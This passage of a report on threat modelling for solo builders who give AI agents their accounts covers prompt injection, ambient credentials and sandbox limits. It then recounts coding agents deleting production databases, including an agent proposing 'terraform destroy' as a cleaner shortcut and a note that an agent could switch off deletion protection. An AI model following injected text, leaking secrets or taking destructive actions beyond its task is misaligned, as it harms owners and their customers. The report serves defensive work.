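# Threat modelling for individual builders and small teams who deploy tool-connected AI agents

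## What a builder's agent can reach and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools until it judges a task finished. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that runs a shell command, queries a database or sends an email. A threat model is a written account of what is worth protecting in a system, what could harm it and how, and what its owners will do about it. In this report, a builder is an individual or a team of up to about ten people that sets up and runs an agent without security staff. Large companies have such staff to write a threat model, but builders write their own or go without.

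Suppose a developer runs a small subscription website alone, from one laptop. Her coding agent can read and edit her files and run commands in a shell, a text interface for starting programs. It is also connected to the service that hosts her source code, the cloud provider that runs the site and its customer database, her email, and the payment service that charges subscribers. Some of these connections use ordinary command-line programs, and others use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through small programs called servers. Each connection depends on a token, a credential string that lets anyone who has it act on an account, and most of her tokens are stored on the laptop.

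### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

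Suppose the developer types that customers are reporting failed renewals, and asks the agent to find the cause and fix it.

1. The program builds the prompt. Her sentence goes in, along with any instruction file in the project folder and the descriptions of her MCP tools. Outside text can already enter here, because whoever wrote an MCP server also wrote its description, and a project copied from a stranger brings the stranger's instruction file with it.
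2. The program sends the prompt to the model provider. This uses the first credential, her model key or login.
3. The model requests a search of the support mailbox. The email server runs the search with her mail token.
4. The program appends the emails it found to the prompt. Anyone who knows the support address can put text here.
5. The next model call contains her instruction and the strangers' emails together. The model asks for a list of failed charges, and the payment tool fetches it with the payment key.
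6. The model requests edits to the code, a test run, an upload to the code host and a deployment. The last two use two more credentials, and the tests execute whatever outside packages the project includes.
7. The model returns a message saying that the fix is live, and the loop stops.

Codex labels the items in the prompt, and Bolin lists the labels in order of weight: system, developer, user, assistant. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of coding-agent security, concludes that agents cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from malicious ones hidden in untrusted content. A prompt injection occurs when an agent follows such text as if its owner had written it. This developer's agent has all three parts of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the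 ability to communicate externally.

The credentials are easier to overlook because the model can use one without seeing it. When the model writes a command to upload code, the upload program finds the stored token itself. Keeping secrets out of the chat window therefore keeps the agent from repeating them there, but the agent can still act with them.

The prompt also has a maximum length. When a conversation nears it, the program replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A developer who typed "never touch the live database" in the morning can't assume that the instruction is still in the prompt a few hours later. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in the project's instruction file. This keeps the rule in the prompt, but the model may still not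 follow it.

### Inherited authority

Operating systems mostly attach permissions to user accounts. With some exceptions, a program can open whatever the user who started it can open, and this includes an agent started from the developer's login. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

The agent's reach includes files the builder never mentioned to it. Cloud command-line tools commonly keep their keys in a credentials file in the home folder. Server login keys sit in another folder nearby, and the code host's tool may keep a token in a third. She may have forgotten that these files exist. An agent trying to find out why a deployment fails has a good reason to open the cloud configuration, even with no attacker involved. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls such access ambient authority, meaning the agent has it because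 of where it runs, regardless of what the task needs.

An agent's default access depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a local machine, it runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off and writing limited to the project folder. A single flag removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. Even without the sandbox, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in current versions and blocks those it rates as risky. Still, the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that the product has no file restrictions by default and can reach authentication keys once it runs a shell command.

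Turning on the sandbox restricts an agent only partly. Anthropic explains that, by default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so the owner has to name each file. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox doesn't extend to MCP tools either. The *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* survey also points out that a sandbox on a laptop can't control what happens at the cloud provider once a command arrives there with a valid token. Claude Code can rewind its file edits, but not a change to a remote database.

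Goel, who works at Microsoft, ran a small experiment that gives some idea of how readily agents use what they can reach. He gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran four invented scenarios ten times each, with and without a simple defence.

| Scenario | Unsafe runs, no defence | Defence | Unsafe runs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell available where reading and writing files would do | 40% | Remove the unneeded tools | 0% |
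| Instructions planted in project files | 90% | Filter the content | 50% |
| Secrets left in the shell's environment | 100% | Remove the secrets | 0% |
| A pipeline script that sends secrets out | 100% | Check scripts against a policy | 0% |

Goel states explicitly that ten runs of an older model on made-up tasks can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real projects. The pattern across the rows is more useful than the rates. Removing the secrets worked every time, since an agent cannot leak a value that isn't there, and it did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Filtering hostile text depended on telling bad sentences from good ones, and half the runs still went wrong.

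Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone induces it to misuse powers it legitimately holds. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the term to Hardy in 1988. The program has permission for what it does, so a check that tests only whether the account may take that action will pass.

### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, by a working group of fifteen practitioners, sets out four questions in *What is threat modeling?* for the people who make or run a system: what they are working on, what can go wrong with it, how they will respond, and whether they did a good enough job. It says everyone should ask these questions, and it lists the belief that threat modelling takes a special talent as a common mistake.

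Adam Shostack, a consultant and member of that group, developed the questions between 2006 and 2014. People often phrase the first one as "what are we building?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) prefers "what are we working on?" because "building" suggests that the whole system needs analysis before anyone can proceed. With his wording, a lone developer can model just the mailbox on the day she connects it.

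Answering the question means listing the users, active components, data and trust boundaries, the categories given in course material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. This developer's list would fit on one page, though finding all the tokens would be tedious.

The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately open-ended because Shostack wants answers from people who have never learned the specialist categories. "The agent emails all my customers by mistake" is a good answer.

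The developer can answer the next question in four ways: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. She could reduce the risk to her payment account by replacing the full-access key with a read-only one. She could eliminate the mailbox as a route by disconnecting it, then reading the relevant emails and pasting them in herself. She might accept that the agent will occasionally break the test site, and transfer part of the cost of a data breach to an insurer. Recording accepted risks can also help, because a later change can make them unacceptable.

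In Shostack's version, the last question is whether we did a "good job". The Manifesto group wrote "good enough" for organisations just starting out, and Shostack worries that this softer wording draws attention away from the long view. It suits builders, who are nearly always just starting out, as long as someone tests something. For example, if the developer has blocked access to her token file, she can test the block by asking the agent to print the file. She should try this once through a shell command and once through the agent's own file-reading tool, because in Claude Code the sandbox's read rules don't apply to that tool.

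### Asset, entry point, trust boundary, scope, blast radius

An asset is anything whose loss, disclosure or misuse would hurt. Here the assets are the customer database, the source code, the money in the payment account and the site's reputation with its customers. The tokens are also assets, because each one gives access to another asset.

An entry point is a place where someone outside can put data into the system, such as the support mailbox. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub. They found that someone who could only view the code and open a report could write text that reached the agent once a repository owner tagged the report for analysis. Far more people may therefore be able to write to an agent than can change the code.

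A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The obvious one is between the internet and the laptop. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) draws another inside the agent, with the tools and the program that runs them on the trusted side and the model on the other, because the model works on text that an attacker may have written. In the developer's setup, that boundary lies between the model's refund request and the payment tool. A rule that the tool enforces there, such as a maximum refund, holds regardless of what the model has read.

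A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. A payment key that can only list charges has a narrower scope than one that can also issue refunds and change the payout account. Keys with a wider scope take less effort to set up, but a key does not record which of its permissions the user meant the agent to use. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, observes that a user who delegates a task does not necessarily intend to hand over every resource within reach.

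Blast radius is everything that can be damaged or disclosed if one component fails or is taken over. If a builder's cloud token covers both the database and its backups, one bad command can destroy both. The personal blog post *Your AI Assistant Is Running As You* (itlackey.dev) equates an agent's blast radius with that of its owner's account. This is a decent first estimate, but it is slightly too high where a service asks for a fingerprint or a code from a phone, which the agent can't supply.

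### Four sources of harm

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. For example, the developer asks the agent to clean up test data, the configuration file lists the test and live databases side by side, and the agent runs the deletion on the live one. According to *Agentao*, this can happen because the model misunderstands a policy, generalises too far from what it has seen, or picks an unsafe action. Screening incoming text would not prevent such a mistake, because all of the text came from the developer.

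An attacker can use hostile text to direct an agent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* describes an attacker who controls content but no code. He cannot alter the tools, but he can write something the model will read, such as an email asking the agent to change the payout account. The text may also outlast the session through saved memory. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) uses a threat model close to a builder's: one developer, one machine, no security training and every action allowed. Gore excludes poisoned memory, arguing that such a setup has no long-term memory. That looks wrong for at least one of the two commercial agents he tested. Anthropic says Claude Code saves notes as it works and loads them at the start of each session.

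A thief who copies a credential can use it without the agent, from another machine where the laptop's sandbox and permission prompts don't apply. Only limits at the provider still work, such as a narrow scope or a spending cap. The agent's own login is also worth stealing. Claude Code stores it in the system keychain on a Mac when that is available, and on Linux in a file that only the owner's account can open. Programs the developer runs normally run as that account, so they can open the file too.

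The remaining source is a malicious or compromised tool or supplier. The tool may be an MCP server, a software package, or a skill (a downloadable package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability). Such a component can do harm without persuading the model of anything. For example, a local MCP server with the user's full access can read the folder of server keys directly. These components may not have been inspected upstream. Anthropic reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not security-audit any MCP server.

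Real incidents combine these sources. Hostile text can lead to a stolen key, and a bad tool can deliver the hostile text. Separating them is still useful because a defence against one source often doesn't protect against another.

### Benign but fallible

Most recent papers on agent security make much the same assumption about the agent. Goel calls it "benign but fallible", meaning it acts in line with its training and instructions but may misread intent, make errors or be influenced by hostile input. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls it "honest but vulnerable", and *AgentBouncer* (2026), on filtering the system calls of coding agents, describes it in much the same way. This is a sensible starting point for a builder because it directs effort at limiting what the agent can do, and those limits work against both mistakes and injected instructions.

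Published threat models for agents rest on assumptions that limit what they cover. Goel assumes that attackers cannot modify the agent's code and that the infrastructure works as designed. *AgentCap* (2026), a system for authorising tool calls, trusts its cryptographic keys and the wrapper around its tools. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), which studies a personal agent that runs with its owner's accounts, trusts the operating system, the agent's core and the servers that run the model. *AgentBouncer* goes further than the others by including malicious tools and poisoned skills, but it assumes that the agent program is unmodified and comes from a trusted vendor. These assumptions are not mistakes, because researchers need to hold some things fixed in order to test others. But a builder who copies one of these threat models will cover error and hostile text and mostly leave out stolen keys and tampered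 suppliers.

These models also tend to assume that the owner will configure the system well. *AgentCap* guarantees that every tool call satisfies the configured policy, but acknowledges that this cannot make up for a policy that permits too much. In a company, someone else might review the policy, but a developer working alone writes it herself, probably in a hurry to get the agent working.

Calling an agent "benign" is an assumption. *AgentBouncer* describes its agent as not malicious but lists misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something other than what its users want, among the agent's faults, which stretches the meaning of "benign". A read-only payment key works the same whatever the cause of a bad request. The assumption matters most when the developer relies on the agent's own report as the safeguard, such as when she asks it whether the backup succeeded and doesn't check herself.

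## Why one-person companies give agents their accounts

Ben Broca runs Polsia mostly from his living room in Sausalito, California. The company sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. The Wall Street Journal profiled him in July 2026 in *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. Seven months after its launch, Polsia had 10,000 paying customers, was on track for $10 million in revenue that year, and had no employees other than Broca. AI tools answer his email, help write and debug code, field customers' requests, sign up new subscribers and grant refunds.

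Broca does have some human help. He told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, a Fortune newsletter, that he could rely on an outside law firm and an infrastructure company instead of hiring. Garfinkle says she is sceptical of all revenue claims by startups in the AI era, and Broca's own figures differ. He told Indie Hackers, in *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, that revenue was nearly $500,000 a month, or close to $6 million a year. Garfinkle reports that in mid-March he gave the annual rate as $4.5 million. The two figures may count different things.

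### The accounts behind each task

The Journal lists tasks and not accounts. The table shows what such tasks ordinarily require, and Broca's own setup may be narrower.

| Task | Accounts it ordinarily needs | What the same access may also permit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer email | Mailbox, to read and send | Writing to anyone in his name; opening password-reset links |
| Write and debug code | Code host; for faults on the live site, the cloud account and its logs | Changing the running product; reading customer data; renting servers |
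| Field customers' requests | Support inbox and customer records | Showing one customer's records to another |
| Sign up subscribers | User database and payment service | Altering existing accounts and charges |
| Grant refunds | Payment service, with permission to send money out | Refunding payments that nobody disputed |

Access to a mailbox can expose the most other accounts, because many online services send password-reset links by email. An agent that reads those messages may be able to get into accounts its owner never connected to it, unless the service also requires a code from a phone.

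A one-person company with 10,000 customers depends on its agent to finish tasks, and the agent needs an account to do that. If Broca kept the accounts to himself and approved each reply the agent drafted, he would spend five hours a day on approvals, assuming that one customer in a hundred writes each day and each approval takes three minutes.

Broca told Garfinkle that a Polsia customer supplies an idea, and Polsia's agents build the product, fix bugs, handle support and run advertising, working every night and reporting by email. A fault in Polsia's own accounts could therefore affect its customers' businesses, depending on how well the company separates one customer from another.

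Claire Vo, another founder in the Journal's article, uses nine agents for separate functions, including sales, marketing, support and analysis, according to Exame's *Unipessoas milionárias* (2026). Dividing the work this way can reduce the blast radius, but only if each agent has its own credentials.

### How many companies work this way

The payments company Stripe counts thousands of solo operators on its platform with more than $1 million in revenue. The Journal reports that their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that the number with more than $10 million nearly tripled. The Journal does not explain how Stripe identified them. Stripe economists Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) write in *The age of the solopreneur* that the company cannot tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up.

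Government data support this indirectly, because they cover applications to start businesses and do not track which businesses end up being run by one person. Taylor Bowley of the Bank of America Institute analysed US Census Bureau figures and found that applications in the information sector rose nearly 45% in a year. The share of those applicants who planned to hire fell more sharply than in any other industry. Tedeschi and colleagues add that, across all industries, applications from businesses likely to hire stayed roughly level for 18 months while the total rose sharply.

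The Journal also cites a Harvard study of 50,000 startups in which companies focused on AI had 25% fewer employees. That study, Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026), is weaker evidence for one-person companies than the figure suggests. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* explains that the 25% gap comes from nearly 2,900 startups backed by the accelerator Y Combinator, and that the gap was 12% in the much larger sample of venture-backed companies. The average AI startup in the Y Combinator group still had about 13 workers, more than a builder has by this report's definition.

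Kim and Koning also distinguished between staff using AI in their work and a company building AI into the product it sells. Only building it into the product was associated with smaller teams. Companies whose job advertisements named AI coding tools were no smaller once the researchers controlled for other differences. These findings are correlations, so they cannot establish that giving an agent the company's accounts removes the need to hire. Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders* found a smaller gap. Startups founded in 2024 in AI-enabled industries had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar ones founded in 2023.

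Solo founders also don't always work alone. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) found that the share of new startups with one founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025, and that these founders made their first hire earlier than founding teams did. Vo hired an engineer after nine months.

### The companies nobody profiles

Newspapers tend to interview founders whose companies survived, which creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members who are still visible. The Journal's article does include less dramatic cases. Troy Johnston's credit-card app makes about $3,000 a month in profit. Samir Ahmad's coaching business petered out within months, and he went back to a corporate job.

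Broader data suggest that such outcomes are closer to normal. More than half of China's one-person AI companies earn under $1,000 a month, according to the Chinese incubator Honghub, cited in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Бизнес берут в свои руки* ("Taking business into their own hands"). Kommersant doesn't describe how Honghub chose its companies, so the figure is rough.

Stripe's figures have a clearer basis. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) examined startups that incorporated through Atlas, Stripe's company-formation service. Among those with one founder, median revenue in the first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19%. Revenue at the top tenth is now 61 times the median, up from 34 times four years earlier. The number of very successful solo companies can therefore double while the typical one does worse.

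*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) found a similar split in 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software. Solo launches grew much faster than team launches after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, and 97% of solo launches had no update within a year. That last figure was already 95.1% before ChatGPT, and it reflects only updates posted to Product Hunt, so a product could improve for years without being counted as updated.

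A builder earning under $1,000 a month faces many of the same technical risks as Broca, who has raised $30 million from investors, but the builder can't pay anyone to review her setup. A large bill for stolen model usage could exceed everything her business has ever earned.

### A month of contractor time against a month of agent use

A contractor's cost is an hourly rate multiplied by hours. For an agent, the builder pays a subscription and any usage fees beyond it, and also spends time checking the work, which people tend not to count.

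The prices in this example are round assumptions. A contractor who charges $60 an hour and works ten hours a week costs $2,600 a month. An agent with a $200 subscription and $300 in usage fees costs $500. If the builder also spends five hours a week checking the agent's work, and values her time at the same $60 an hour, that adds $1,300, for a total of $1,800. The agent is still cheaper, but the saving drops from $2,100 to $800. Checking costs more than twice as much as the agent itself, so the builder can save more by checking less than by finding a cheaper model.

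Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, an interview with Broca under his other name, Ben Cera, lists Polsia's price as $50 a month plus 20% of revenue. A business with $3,000 in monthly revenue would pay $650, which would buy just under eleven hours of work from the $60-an-hour contractor. At $1,000 in revenue, the fee is $250, or about four hours. For the small companies in Honghub's figure, the alternative to an agent is rarely a contractor, and usually the owner either does the work herself or leaves it undone.

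Usage fees are harder to predict than subscriptions because one request can set off hundreds of model calls. Broca told the Journal he was losing money on many customers' accounts while he paid usage fees to run their requests on Anthropic's Claude. Polsia's $50 monthly price covers only about $1.67 in fees a night. If a customer's nightly run cost $2.50 in model fees, Polsia would pay $75 a month to serve that customer, and a new business with no revenue would contribute nothing through the 20% share.

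Broca has since switched to free open-source models from China. He pays no licence fee, but running the models still costs money, whether he rents computers or pays a hosting company for access. The switch also changes his suppliers and may change how his agents respond to hostile text, since models differ in this. Any safeguard that relied on Claude's caution would need retesting. The Journal's article does not describe his safeguards, so the switch shows only that cost affected his choice of model.

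Broca has saved millions in salaries, according to the Journal. But Carta's *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (Walker, 2026) reports that AI startups spend as much as ever or more, as model usage replaces payroll. Yuri Ammosov, who heads a machine-learning centre at a Moscow university, told Kommersant that people become cheaper than AI services again once yearly turnover passes about 10 million roubles (on the order of $100,000). Broca's company is far above that threshold, so if the threshold is real, it doesn't apply to every company.

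### Whether the speed is real

Builders who give an agent more access expect to get more done. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested part of that expectation using activity data from GitHub, a code-hosting service, and AI-use records for more than 100,000 developers. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers, before and after adoption. Commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

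Much less of this gain reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% gain shrank to 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases. They also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to steps that still need a person. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is 0.25. A value of zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A standard economic formula with that elasticity shows how tight the limit is. Suppose AI and human effort start with equal weight, AI's contribution grows to 2.8 times its old level, and human effort stays fixed:

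Output = (0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Output rises by about 24%. However much AI's contribution grew, output would rise by no more than 26%, because human effort would limit it. This is an illustration that assumes equal weights, not the paper's own calculation.

For a builder, the human steps include deciding what to make, testing it and approving its release. She can skip some of them by letting the agent deploy code without her. Demirer and colleagues did not study this choice, but their result explains its appeal, because once the agent writes code faster than she can check it, her checking becomes the slowest part of the work.

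Estimates of the productivity gain vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used software that recognises AI-written Python functions to examine over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. This is hard to compare with the 180% figure, which comes from a study that identified AI use from tool records rather than from the code.

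Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises because keener developers may adopt AI first. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave sixteen experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The AI tools they used are now old. The software vendor Uvik reports that METR's February 2026 update puts the original slowdown between 2% and 39%, and that METR's later data were too weak for a precise current estimate. Uvik also describes a 2026 paper by Cui and colleagues that pooled three trials covering 4,867 developers at large companies. Developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%.

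None of these trials tested a lone builder who gives an agent her mailbox and payment key. Some of the benefit to her may lie outside coding, such as in support messages she no longer has to answer. METR's trial also gives a reason to be cautious about her own estimate of the time saved, but she will decide how much access to grant based on that estimate, whether or not it is accurate.

### Daily gains and rare losses

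Suppose broad access saves a builder twenty minutes each working day, compared with using an isolated agent and reviewing its actions. Over 250 days that is about 83 hours, worth $5,000 at $60 an hour. Suppose broad access also adds a one-in-fifty chance each year of an accident costing $100,000, which is an expected loss of $2,000 a year. With these invented numbers, broad access looks like a sensible choice.

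But she does not know the one-in-fifty figure, and experience is a poor way to learn it. After three years, about 94% of builders facing those odds would have saved time every day and had no accident, and could easily conclude that the risk was close to zero. The other 6% would learn of the risk only after an accident.

The calculation also includes only her own losses. A builder earning $1,000 a month may be unable to pay for $100,000 of damage, so customers whose data leaked or disappeared will bear part of it. She has less reason to prevent harm to other people.

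By the same arithmetic, some precautions are worth taking. Replacing a full-access payment key with a restricted one might take half an hour, or $30 of her time. If it removes just a tenth of the expected loss, it saves $200 a year. Narrow keys, separate backups and spending caps mostly take time only once, but approving every action takes time every day, so that is the precaution she has the strongest incentive to skimp on.

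Outside pressure can add to this. MIT Sloan reports that many entrepreneurs and investors judge AI startups by annual recurring revenue per full-time employee. Hiring a security engineer immediately lowers that figure, and any accidents the engineer prevents don't raise it. Examples from other companies may also encourage wider access. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 startups, researchers told some companies how others had reorganised their work around AI, and those companies found 44% more uses for it. Each new use may need another connected account, though the researchers did not measure that.

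The most direct evidence that builders grant broad access to save time comes from Every, a publisher with a small consulting team. The team built an agent called Claudie, which runs around the clock on its own computer. They gave it its own email address and social media accounts, access to the company's Google documents, and a browser with logged-in sessions. Nityesh Agarwal, the engineer who maintains Claudie, writes that the team chose this much access because "it was the fastest way to understand what it could do."

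The team later restricted Claudie's access. A script now blocks it from sending email, no matter who asks, and Agarwal acknowledges that this has a downside for the business. He writes that the discovery of malicious code in two popular software packages in March 2026 made the team face the risks of an agent that runs unattended. Attackers had also found Claudie's unpublished email address and sent messages posing as the chief executive, which Claudie sorted into spam. Agarwal still advises others to start with full access and then remove the permissions they can do without. This shows which permissions an agent uses, but it leaves the agent most exposed in its first weeks, when its owner knows least about how it behaves. A builder could learn much of this by using a test mailbox and invented customer records.

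One team's account can't show how common this is. Cost has shaped other setups too. The next section describes a developer who shared infrastructure between projects to save money. But the studies of solo companies did not measure security, and the productivity studies counted code and tasks. Competition may plausibly make builders less careful, or people working alone may have more accidents than small teams, but none of this research tests either claim.

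Ignorance could also explain many of these setups. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a builder who has never weighed speed against safety also ends up giving the agent broad access. Someone who skips isolation because setting it up would take an afternoon needs a quicker way to do it, while someone who has never heard of the sandbox would be better served by having it on by default.

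## Two production databases deleted by coding agents

Alexey Grigorev put two websites on shared infrastructure to save $5 to $10 a month. In February 2026 his coding agent deleted nearly all of that infrastructure, including a database with 2.5 years of students' work. Two months later another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Neither case involved an attacker, and both owners eventually got their data back. At least one similar loss had happened before. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reports that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the founder Jason Lemkin, which Replit later restored.

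Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is a separate copy for testing. Grigorev's agent was setting up a new site, and the PocketOS agent was working in staging, but both had credentials that gave them access to production.

### How Terraform keeps track of what exists

Grigorev managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that sets up cloud resources such as databases, networks and servers. The user describes the resources in text files, and Terraform creates them through the cloud provider's API (application programming interface), the set of requests a service accepts from other programs. Terraform also writes a state file, which matches each resource in the text files to a real one in the cloud account.

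The command `terraform plan` compares the text files with the state file and lists the changes needed. `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file.

Terraform doesn't search the account for resources that are missing from the state file. If the file is gone, Terraform treats a site that has run for years as not yet built. The same destroy command can delete nothing, a few leftover resources or everything a business runs on, depending on which state file is in the folder. Grigorev's folder went through all three stages in about an hour.

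| State file in the folder | What apply would do | What destroy would delete |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a new laptop | Build a second copy of everything | Nothing |
| One written during an interrupted apply | Build the rest of the second copy | The duplicates built so far |
| The production file from the old laptop | Add the few resources for the new site | The course platform and its database |

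### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups, and he runs its course platform without other developers. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it. He has told the story twice, first in a newsletter, as Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and then in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Together they give this sequence:

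1. Grigorev wanted to move the website of a new project to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform project for it. He added it to the course platform's project instead, so that both sites could use the same private network.
2. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, the agent ran plan and then apply on his new laptop. He thought the state file was in AWS storage, but it was on his old computer.
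3. The plan listed about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six. Claude Code was in bypass mode, a setting in which the agent acts without permission prompts, so it was already applying the plan while he took this in. He stopped it, but it had created some duplicates.
4. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. The agent began deleting them through AWS's command-line program.
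5. Meanwhile he copied an archive containing the real state file from the old computer, and told the agent about it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the production one. He didn't notice.
6. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. This seemed reasonable to him, and he let it run.
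7. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. The nightly snapshots, which are saved copies of the database, went too.

In the newsletter, the agent says it can't finish the deletions one by one and that destroy would be cleaner. In the interview, it calls the one-by-one method boring. At least one of these is a paraphrase, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. According to Rootly's summary, Grigorev approved the command, but he says he saw it and didn't stop it. In bypass mode, there was probably no approval prompt.

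His timeline also mentions an "auto-approve" command. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for the user to type "yes". The auto-approve option skips that step. If the option was on for the destroy command, he had lost two confirmations, one in the agent and one in Terraform.

Grigorev was calm at first, because he knew AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The event log listed that night's backup, but he could not open it. Filing a technical support request required a paid plan, so he bought one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in 40 minutes and found a snapshot that his own console didn't show. AWS needed about a day to make it available. The restored course-answers table had 1,943,200 rows.

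If AWS restored the 2 a.m. backup, up to 21 hours of submissions would have been missing, but Grigorev doesn't mention a gap. He told Rootly that AWS deletes a managed database's backups along with the database. According to his newsletter, AWS support said the deletion request included an instruction to delete everything, which suggests that different settings might have kept the backups.

### What would have saved the course data

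A separate Terraform project would almost certainly have prevented the loss. The new site would have had its own state file, correctly empty at the start, and a destroy command in that folder could not have touched the course platform. Grigorev could still have saved the $5 to $10 by sharing the network, because Terraform can refer to an existing network without managing it. He seems to have treated sharing the network and sharing the state file as a single decision.

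Keeping the state file in shared storage would have stopped this chain of events at the second step, because the plan would have listed only the new resources. But production and the new site would still have shared one state file, so a later cleanup could have destroyed both.

A pause between plan and apply would probably have worked too, because Grigorev recognised that a hundred resources was wrong as soon as he saw the number. A pause before destroy seems less likely to have worked. He had already accepted the proposal and would have had to spot the production database in the list, and people often approve such requests without reading them.

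He could also have left the duplicates running until the next day and paid some rent for them. Or he could have unpacked the archive in another folder, and `destroy` would then have deleted only the duplicates.

With the deletion protection setting on, AWS would have refused to delete the database until someone turned the setting off. The site would still have gone down when its servers disappeared. Grigorev acknowledges that a command can remove the protection, so an agent with his credentials could remove it too. Deletion protection works well against a broad command that includes the database by accident, but less well against an agent that tries to get around the refusal.

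An independent backup would have let him restore the data that night without waiting for AWS, and would have made permanent loss very unlikely, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

Removing almost any link in the chain of events would therefore have saved the data, which is common in accidents of this kind and makes hindsight misleading. Each decision seemed harmless when he made it, and the next accident will involve different decisions. The most useful fixes, such as separate state files and independent backups, don't require the owner to notice anything at 11 p.m.

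After the deletion, Grigorev gave the new site its own Terraform project, moved the state file to AWS storage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. A nightly job now exports the database to files that Terraform does not manage. At about 3 a.m., a second job builds a fresh database from the latest backup, tests it with a simple query, and then stops it so that he pays only for storage. Most backups are not tested this thoroughly. He also stopped letting the agent run Terraform. It can draft a plan, but he reviews it and runs the commands himself.

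He kept everything in one AWS account. He told Rootly that separate accounts for development and production would make this accident technically impossible, but he considers the overhead too much for one person. His new backups appear to be in the same account as the database. They would survive another `terraform destroy`, but an agent holding credentials with full control of the account could delete them. It couldn't delete a copy in a second account whose credential isn't on the laptop.

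### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day. PocketOS hosted its systems with Railway, a cloud company, and kept the database on a Railway volume, a storage disk that attaches to a running service. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool that can run models from several companies, and it was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

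The sequence comes from Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from Railway's reply, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*:

1. Crane had created a Railway token so that he could add and remove web domains from the command line. It remained in a file on a developer's machine.
2. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
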